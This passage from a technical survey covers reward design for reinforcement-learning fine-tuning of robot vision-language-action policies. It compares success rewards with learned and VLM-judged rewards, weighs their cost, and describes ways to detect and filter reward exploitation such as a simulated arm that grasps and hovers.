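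*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) uses the single success or failure result from each episode to give each step its own weight. The weighting favours steps that keep success possible while the outcome is in doubt, and favours speed only once success is likely. On three two-armed tasks with physical robots, success rose from 36% to 92%, from 44% to 88%, and from 12% to 38%. Training also included interventions during attempts, which may account for part of the gain.

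The results of training with only a success reward depend on the starting policy. In *EXIMO* (2026), a small second policy learns from a success reward to correct a VLA policy's actions, and it learns better if the VLA policy already succeeds at a non-trivial rate. *RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* (2026) covers the opposite case, a VLA policy on a new robot with no demonstrations. That policy learned from a dense simulator reward and averaged 53.5% on a test of moving in instructed directions.

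### One score for the whole attempt

Deng and colleagues take a middle course. They add a single score q between 0 and 1 for each attempt:

r = r_success + 0.2 · q

In the main experiments, q measures how well the robot avoided contact with objects it had no reason to touch, based on contact forces in the simulator. The weight is below 1, so any success still earns more than any failure. Among attempts with the same outcome, q determines the ranking, so GRPO rarely has to discard a group. On four two-armed tasks with five seeds each, the policy matched the best success rate of success-only GRPO with 22% to 56% fewer attempts.

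They also varied the weight and replaced the score with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of attempts saved. Here the target is a success rate that gives less credit to attempts with unwanted contacts, which favours the contact score.

| Weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a pot, contact score | 56% | 49% | 45% | 25% | 53% |
| Lift a pot, random score | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached |
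| Move a can, contact score | 41% | 48% | 41% | 3% | not reached |
| Move a can, random score | 24% | 33% | not reached | not reached | not reached |

The contact score worked about equally well at any weight below 1 and became unreliable above that. The random score saved a quarter to a third of the attempts on one task, so part of the benefit there may come simply from breaking ties. Tests of a learned reward with GRPO should include a random score as a control.

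The way the advantage is calculated can also cancel the weight. When every attempt in a group fails, all the differences in reward come from q, so standard GRPO cancels the weight when it divides by the spread of the rewards, as it can with Jin and Zhang's subgoal weights. Lowering the weight would have no effect on these groups until it reached exactly zero. Deng and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts without dividing by the spread.

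A visual version of the contact score also worked, in which a VLM with no extra training judged whether the robot had touched the wrong objects. Its judgments agreed only moderately with the simulator's (F1 of about 0.77, where 1 is perfect). The three contact scores tested on the pot task saved 38% to 56% of attempts, and the VLM's saved the least.

Adding the contact score can also correct a flaw in the success reward. The can task counts as complete when the can stands beside the pot, so a policy can succeed by pushing the pot towards the can. This happened in 0.7% to 7.0% of successes with the success reward alone, depending on the seed, and in 0.6% to 1.3% with the contact score added.

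### When the extra reward pays for itself

If a learned reward makes each attempt c times as expensive and reduces the number of attempts by a fraction s, it saves resources only if

(1 − s) · c < 1

With the threefold increase in time in *WoVR*, the reward must save more than 67% of the attempts to shorten training. None of the savings that Deng and colleagues measured is that large, but their VLM judge added only 4.8% to training time, so it shortens training once it saves 5% of the attempts. The threefold increase applies only to collecting attempts, so if collection takes 70% of total training time, c is 2.4 and the threshold is 58%.

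The added computing time grows with the number of queries. Wu and colleagues' progress model takes 0.36 seconds per query. They query it every ten steps and reuse the score in between. A run of 768,000 steps therefore needs 76,800 queries, which take 7.7 hours if they run one after another. Querying at every step would take 77 hours. The model that compares two images writes out its reasoning first and needs 7.1 seconds per query, or more than six days for the same 76,800 queries. Querying every five steps instead of every ten brought no consistent gain. Lee, Xie and colleagues avoid most of this time by asking the VLM for a path at the start and computing the score at each step from distances.

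The learned reward is easier to justify on a physical robot. If the robot acts ten times per second and queries the progress model every ten actions, as Wu and colleagues do, the model has to process only one query per second, which it can do in time. Robot time is then the main expense, so c is close to 1 and even a modest saving in attempts is worthwhile.

If a policy succeeds about 40% of the time in simulation and most groups contain both successes and failures, training on success alone is the sensible default. *WoVR* found no lasting benefit from progress scores, and when Fang and colleagues added such scores to the success reward, their results were only competitive or somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues' results with SAPO also suggest that a denser reward is not always better than one for completed subtasks. Adding a discount on late successes takes no extra effort. If every attempt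 fails in most groups, a score for the whole attempt is the easiest next step, and a few more demonstrations may help as much. A score at every step is easiest to justify on a physical robot that succeeds in perhaps 5% to 25% of attempts, where Lee, Xie and colleagues saw gains of 20 to 30 points.

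## Detecting exploitation and withholding the learned reward where it is wrong

The total reward doesn't show when a policy starts to exploit the learned reward, because exploits such as hovering raise the total too. To detect exploitation, researchers need to log the two rewards separately and occasionally watch what the robot is doing.

### What to record and watch

The training code should total each episode's success reward and learned reward separately, and record the learned reward before multiplying it by the weight. If it records only the weighted value, halving the weight looks the same in the logs as the policy earning half as much learned reward.

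The most useful plot shows success rate against average learned return, with one point per checkpoint. While the learned reward is a good guide, both numbers rise together. If learned return keeps rising while success stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the learned reward. Chance can also produce an apparent fall in success, so each point needs enough evaluation episodes. A fall from 60% to 40% is 2.9 standard errors with 100 episodes per checkpoint, but only 1.3 with 20.

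Someone should then watch the failures with the highest learned returns, perhaps ten per checkpoint. They show which behaviour the reward model overrates, and further training will make that behaviour more common. A random sample of failures is less useful because it mostly shows clumsy attempts.

If success ends the episode, failures can also collect more reward because they last longer. An arm that opens the drawer in 100 steps at an average score of 0.5 collects 50, while one that waits for 500 steps at 0.3 collects 150. The reward model correctly scores the success higher per step, so the problem is giving the raw score at every step. If failures also score higher per step, the model is wrong. Logging both the sum and the average score for each episode distinguishes the two cases.

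Comparing the policy with the sparse-only baseline from the weight sweep also helps detect exploitation. The comparison should cover all of training, because a policy can beat the baseline while it exploits the learned reward.

### A robot that grasps and hovers

Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026) found such a case while testing an optimiser in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*. They trained flow policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small steps. Their algorithm, like PPO, limits how far each update can move the policy. They compared PPO's usual clipping with ASPO, which treats better-than-expected actions the same way but is more cautious about making worse-than-expected actions less likely.

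In the comparison, a simulated arm had to grasp and lift an object. Training started from a random policy, with ten seeds and the best settings found for each method. The table shows final success over 100 evaluation episodes per seed.

| Reward | Training steps | PPO clipping | ASPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | 1 million | 81% | 28% |
| Success reward alone | 2 million | 73% | 7% |

With ASPO and the dense reward, success rose at first and then fell, while the return from the dense reward stayed fairly high. Recordings showed that success fell because the robot grasped the object and hovered, which earned dense reward without completing the lift.

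The dense reward was hand-designed rather than learned from images, so the robot's exploit did not depend on a misjudged image. PPO clipping reached 81% with the same reward, so the reward alone did not determine the outcome. A reward that works with one optimiser can fail with another, so anyone who changes the algorithm should repeat the checks. Yi and colleagues recommend ASPO for dense rewards that closely follow task completion, PPO clipping for sparse ones, and caution with ASPO where a policy could exploit the shaping.

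The results don't show whether hovering earned more than finishing or whether the ASPO policies were merely stuck.

With ASPO, training with the dense reward ended at 28% success, while training with the success reward ended at 7% despite twice as many steps. These final rates alone suggest that the dense reward helped. The exploitation is visible only in the fall from an earlier peak. Choosing a checkpoint by dense return could also have meant keeping a policy that hovers.

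### Why false positives can do more harm than false negatives

A learned reward can also produce false negatives, giving low scores to states that advance the task. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives are more harmful. Training pushes the policy toward high rewards, so it visits overrated states more and more often. In an underrated state, the robot only lacks guidance, much as it would with the success reward alone.

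Their formal argument treats the visual score as an estimate h(s) of V\*(s), the best return still achievable from state s. An earlier analysis, which they build on, bounds the loss that the estimate causes by a multiple of two discounted sums:

- V\*(s) − h(s), along the path of the best policy
- h(s) − Ṽ\*(s), along the path of the policy in training, where Ṽ\* is the best value under the modified reward

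The estimate h is pessimistic if every state s has an action for which the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state is, in expectation, at least h(s). The second sum is then never positive, so only the first matters. An overestimate breaks this condition, and the second sum can then grow because training draws the policy towards the overrated states.

The argument shows how false positives could be worse, but not that they always are. It compares upper bounds, and a larger bound doesn't guarantee a larger loss. Underestimates also increase the first sum.

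#### Experiments in games and navigation

Huang, Liu and colleagues tested visual rewards in three environments: the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a navigation task in Minigrid, and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. They fine-tuned CLIP to score an agent's progress through a list of written instructions, and trained all agents with PPO. The table shows a score that combines success rates across subtasks. The visual reward here uses only the latest image.

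| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's reward alone | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With an exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| With the visual reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With a binary visual reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| With a binary reward, reduced when frequent | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| The same, with the exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

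The ordinary visual reward lowered the score in all three environments, though only slightly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Crafter result is hard to interpret, because the fixed list of instructions itself held the agent back. For example, it included no instruction for what to do when zombies attacked.

A more direct test in *Montezuma's Revenge* used simulated reward models that read the agent's position from the game. All four agents in the table also received an exploration bonus.

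| Simulated reward | Reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Correct | 100% |
| Correct, plus small rewards near each target | 73.3% |
| Rewards for instructions completed in any order | 16.7% |

When the agent was rewarded for being near each target, it could earn reward by falling off a cliff close to the right place. It kept walking to the exit door without the key when it could earn the rewards in any order. Huang, Liu and colleagues treat the agent with no simulated reward as the extreme case of false negatives, and that agent succeeded every time.

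That agent still had its exploration bonus. Without the bonus, PPO never reached the exit, and adding the correct reward raised its success rate to 100%. The missing guidance was harmless only because the bonus led the agent to the goal. For a robot arm, demonstrations or a policy that already succeeds sometimes could serve the same purpose.

Another experiment removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added small false ones over the same percentage of the map. The false rewards did more damage, but there were also many more of them, because a map has many more locations than subgoals.

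#### A reward given once

The binary reward in the earlier table, which the paper calls BiMI in its full form, is

r = max(b − f, 0)

Here b is 1 if the similarity score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, and f is the fraction of steps on which the same instruction passed under the previous policy. About 90% of known correct matches pass the threshold. The agent receives the reward once and then moves on to the next instruction, so it can't collect more by waiting. If an instruction passes on 60% of steps regardless of what the agent does, the reward for that instruction drops to 0.4.

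The frequency term also penalises behaviour that has to be frequent. In Crafter, the agent must drink repeatedly to survive, and adding the term lowered the agent's score from 10.7 to 8.0.

The same mechanism occurs in manipulation, but the size of the effect may differ. The stuck policies in FuRL (Fu and colleagues) also settled in a state that the visual model overrated. A one-time reward for gripping the handle would not reward the arm for staying there, but it would also give no guidance during the pull, which might be the hard part of the task. Huang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their very sparse, long tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding partial success can help exploration. Minigrid's abstract shapes also look nothing like the photographs used to train CLIP, so the visual rewards in Minigrid may have been unusually poor.

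### Filtering single images with a noise threshold

Annealing lowers the learned reward in every state. A filter can instead withhold it only where the score is doubtful. The filter in *MARVL* depends only on the score of the current image, not on the training step or recent success.

Zhou and colleagues record the scores from the first 10,000 steps, when the robot acts at random, and set the threshold θ at their 97th percentile. From then on, a score S becomes

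r_learned = 1/(1 + exp(−100(S − θ)))

This is a steep sigmoid. The table shows how quickly it rises, along with the contribution at their weight of 0.05.

| Score relative to the threshold | Learned reward | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 below | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| 0.02 below | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 0.02 above | 0.88 | 0.044 |
| 0.05 above | 0.993 | 0.050 |

Small scores from irrelevant movement fall to almost zero, while a rise of a few hundredths in cosine similarity can raise the reward from near 0 to near 1.

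In the ablation, Zhou and colleagues used the raw scores instead. The robot learned to open a door more slowly, and its performance at pressing a button collapsed during training. The paper reports this comparison as learning curves for only two Meta-World tasks. The button result is more interesting because a collapse after earlier success suggests that slow exploration was not the only problem the filter prevented.

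They also tried a moving average and a Kalman filter, which combines each new score with a prediction from earlier ones. Both work over time instead of on single images. The robot learned with all three filters. The moving average sometimes delayed the reward for sudden progress, and the Kalman filter's results depended more on its settings and varied more between tasks.

Random motion rarely produces the states that a half-trained policy exploits, so a threshold based on it can fail to filter them out. If an arm learns to hover beside the handle at a score well above θ, the filter raises its reward to almost 1. In the earlier break-even example, raising the hovering score from 0.3 to 0.99 lowers the break-even weight from 0.033 to 0.010, so the weight should be set after filtering. Zhou and colleagues built on the code of Fu and colleagues, who used a reward of −1 for every unfinished step.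 With that reward, hovering would be unattractive at a weight of 0.05.

Filtering also can't fix a score that barely depends on the task. To test for this, Zhou and colleagues compared images from five tasks with the instructions for all five. Each image should match its own instruction best, but with the original CLIP model the correct pairs scored barely higher than the mismatched ones. The image vectors also grouped by camera angle instead of by task. Fine-tuning on 500 images from several angles largely corrected both problems. Running the same test on a new reward model takes minutes and can prevent a wasted training run.

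### A gate calibrated on one demonstration

*RARM* takes its threshold from a successful attempt instead of random motion. Its model compares two five-frame clips and outputs how well they match. It is trained on ordinary, unlabeled videos to match clips from the same part of a video, but not clips from different parts, different videos or the same part played backwards.

For a new task, *RARM* needs one successful demonstration, which it divides into overlapping clips. Each clip has a progress value between 0 and 1, according to its position. During reinforcement learning, the calculation at each step is:

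1. Compare the robot's latest clip with every clip in the demonstration and find the best match.
2. Check whether the match passes that clip's own threshold, which comes from comparing the demonstration with itself.
3. If it passes and its progress value is a new high for the episode, record the new value and give a reward of 1. Otherwise, keep the old value and give 0.

The gate matters more here than with a reward that can fall again. Suppose the demonstration has 50 clips, and a false match places the robot at clip 45 when it has barely moved. The robot receives a reward of only 1 for the mistake, but just the last five clips can then give any reward, so it loses most of its guidance for the rest of the episode.

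#### Results with and without the gate

The simulated experiments cover four Meta-World tasks and five long LIBERO tasks, with one million steps and five seeds each. Every method combined its own learned reward with the success reward. *RARM* had the highest overall success, ahead of RoboCLIP, GVL and three other reward models. On one task from each suite, performance fell when the gate was removed and when it was too strict, so false negatives are harmful in manipulation too.

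The paper also scores one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth, and divides the failure's total learned reward by the success's. To make the comparison fair, every model gives a reward of 1 each time its output reaches a new high.

| Reward model | Failure's reward divided by success's reward |
|---|---|
| *RARM* | 0.50 |
| VIP | 0.82 |
| RoboDopamine | 0.84 |
| RoboMeter | 0.88 |
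| GVL | 0.97 |
| *RARM* without its gate | 1.89 |

Without the gate, the failure earned almost twice as much as the success, a worse result than for any competing model. The gate therefore accounts for the advantage in this example. Part of the change may come from the successful attempt, where an early false match would block later rewards. One pair of attempts is very little evidence about reward models in general, but anyone with a few recorded successes and failures can calculate the ratio as an easy check before training.

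On real robots, *RARM* used DSRL to steer π0, as Fang and colleagues did. The table compares *RARM*'s reward with a binary success reward after 30 training attempts. The last column gives the results of a two-sided Fisher's exact test.

| Task | Success reward | *RARM* | Chance of a gap this large if the reward had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 16/30 | 19/30 | 60% |
| Pick up an eraser | 9/30 | 17/30 | 7% |
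| Hand over an object between two arms | 5/30 | 14/30 | 2.5% |

Across these tasks, total successes rose from 30 to 50 out of 90, a difference of about three standard errors. *RARM* also stayed ahead after 60 and 90 training attempts. This is stronger evidence than the ten-trial comparisons in *DenseReward*, but it doesn't account for variation between training runs. The largest gain was on the handover, where the starting policy succeeded in fewer than one attempt in ten.

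#### Calibrating on the failures that matter

A threshold set from a successful demonstration controls how often the filter rejects real progress, but not how often it accepts a failure. A threshold set from random motion limits how often it accepts failures, but only those produced by random motion. Neither threshold uses the failures of a half-trained policy, which are the ones a robot learns to exploit.

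The high-scoring failures found during monitoring can fill this gap. If they pass the filter but successful attempts score clearly higher, raising the threshold to a value between the two groups will filter out the failures. If the groups' scores overlap, no threshold will separate them, and the robot needs a better model or another camera. Changing the threshold or the reward model also makes the learned rewards in a replay buffer outdated.

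### When a model also judges success

The checks so far assume that the success signal is correct. A simulator can provide a correct signal, but a real robot often relies on a classifier that detects success from camera images. Both rewards can then be wrong, and the plot of success against learned return can look normal while the robot fails. This happened in the nut-assembly experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, where the robot never assembled the nut.

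Lowering the weight on the learned reward does not help in this case, because a false success still earns the full success reward, and that reward's share of the total grows as the learned reward shrinks. False successes would even cause a success-driven schedule to lower the weight.

A classifier that looks reliable in validation can also be unreliable at the start of training, when real successes are rare. Suppose it recognises 97% of successes and wrongly accepts 2% of failures. If half the validation examples are successes, 98% of its positive judgments are correct, but if the robot succeeds in 1% of its training attempts, only 33% of the positive judgments are correct. Exploitation makes this worse, because the policy learns to produce the failures that the classifier accepts.

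Huang, Liu and colleagues similarly warn that a reward model with a validation precision of 0.98 can still produce a poor agent. Their example comes from Crafter, where the instructions also limited the agent's performance. The precision figure is doubtful, because the recall of 0.97 and F1 score of 0.85 in the same results would imply a precision of about 0.76.

#### Selecting a prompt to limit false positives

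*From Demonstrations to Rewards* proposes a method, Demo2Reward, that changes the VLM's instructions but not its weights. It uses 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. Every demonstration provides many clips, each running from the start to a different frame. A VLM judges whether each clip shows success, and a second VLM sees some of the mistakes and rewrites the prompt. The method keeps the new prompt if it improves the following objective, and repeats this 100 times:

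true-negative rate + 0.01 × true-positive rate

The true-negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the VLM rejects, and the true-positive rate is the share of completed clips that it accepts. The table shows the effect on a can pick-and-place task, with two hypothetical prompts for comparison.

| Prompt | False positives | Successes recognised | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 100% | 0.749 |
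| Optimised | 0% | 68.8% | 1.007 |
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| Hypothetical: recognises every success, with a few errors | 1% | 100% | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, a prompt that recognises every success but accepts 1% of unfinished clips scores no better than one that never gives a reward, because the objective is extremely strict about false positives. The search sometimes gets stuck at a prompt that never gives a reward, so the method runs it several times with different starting points and VLMs and keeps the best result. Each run takes 1.5 to 4 hours and is done before robot training begins.

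Missing almost a third of successes is tolerable if the misses are random, because the reward still favors success, though it shrinks to 0.69 on average. The break-even weight shrinks with it, from 0.033 to 0.023 in the earlier example. If the misses depend on how the success looks, for example because the gripper hides the can, the robot may learn to prefer one way of finishing.

#### Effect on robot training

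The experiments query the VLM only once, at the end of each episode, so the robot can't collect repeated false successes by hovering. On four Meta-World tasks with ten seeds, the optimised prompts raised success by up to 40% over the original instructions. When the task was pushing a coffee mug, they performed nearly as well as training on the true success reward.

On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, the optimised prompt gave about 20% higher success than the original prompt after around 100 episodes, averaged over three seeds. It did about as well as a hand-written success criterion. The robot received no separate progress score, so these results support better success detection but do not test the weighted sum.

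The 0% false-positive rate may also not hold during training, because the unfinished clips all come from demonstrations that later succeed. They show a can on its way to the target, but not a can dropped beside it or an empty gripper making the right motion. A policy in training will produce such failures, so adding a few of them to the prompt search would test the VLM on cases that matter more.

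*From Demonstrations to Rewards* also warns that a prompt may overfit to the camera view or lighting. Some optimised prompts even describe a blue stick as red, because that wording matches how the VLM interprets the image. Such prompts need retesting whenever the camera or the VLM changes.

#### Checking the judge

Throughout training, a person should regularly review a random sample of the attempts that the classifier labels successful, as well as the failures with the highest progress scores, because an accurate classifier can become inaccurate as the policy changes. If a reviewer checks 50 labeled successes and all are real, the share of false successes is probably below about 6%, the upper end of a 95% interval.

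It also helps to base the two rewards on different evidence. If one VLM judges both progress and success from one camera, a gripper that hides the gap between lid and pot can make both judgments wrong. A second camera or a contact sensor makes it less likely that both rewards are wrong at the same time.

### What to change first

Several problems produce similar learning curves, so the table combines the curves with what a person sees in the recordings.

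| What the records show | Likely cause | First change |
|---|---|---|
| Learned return stays high or rises while success falls, and the robot hovers | Hovering pays more than finishing | Compare their returns, then set the weight below break-even |
| The robot hovers and has never succeeded, although finishing would pay more | The policy is stuck | Add demonstrations or start some episodes near the goal |
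| Failures earn more than successes per episode, but less per step | Longer episodes collect more raw score | Reward the change in score |
| Failures earn more than successes per step | The model misjudges the images | Test the instruction and camera, then try another model |
| Success is below the sparse-only baseline, and small scores appear during irrelevant motion | Noise in the learned reward | Add a noise threshold |
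| Even successful demonstrations earn almost no learned reward | The filter is too strict | Lower its threshold |
| Measured success rises, but recordings show failures | The success classifier accepts false successes | Correct the classifier before changing the weight |
| Success falls soon after the weight drops | The decay started too early or went too fast | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the weight more slowly |
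| Success matches the sparse-only baseline throughout | The learned reward adds nothing | Remove it |
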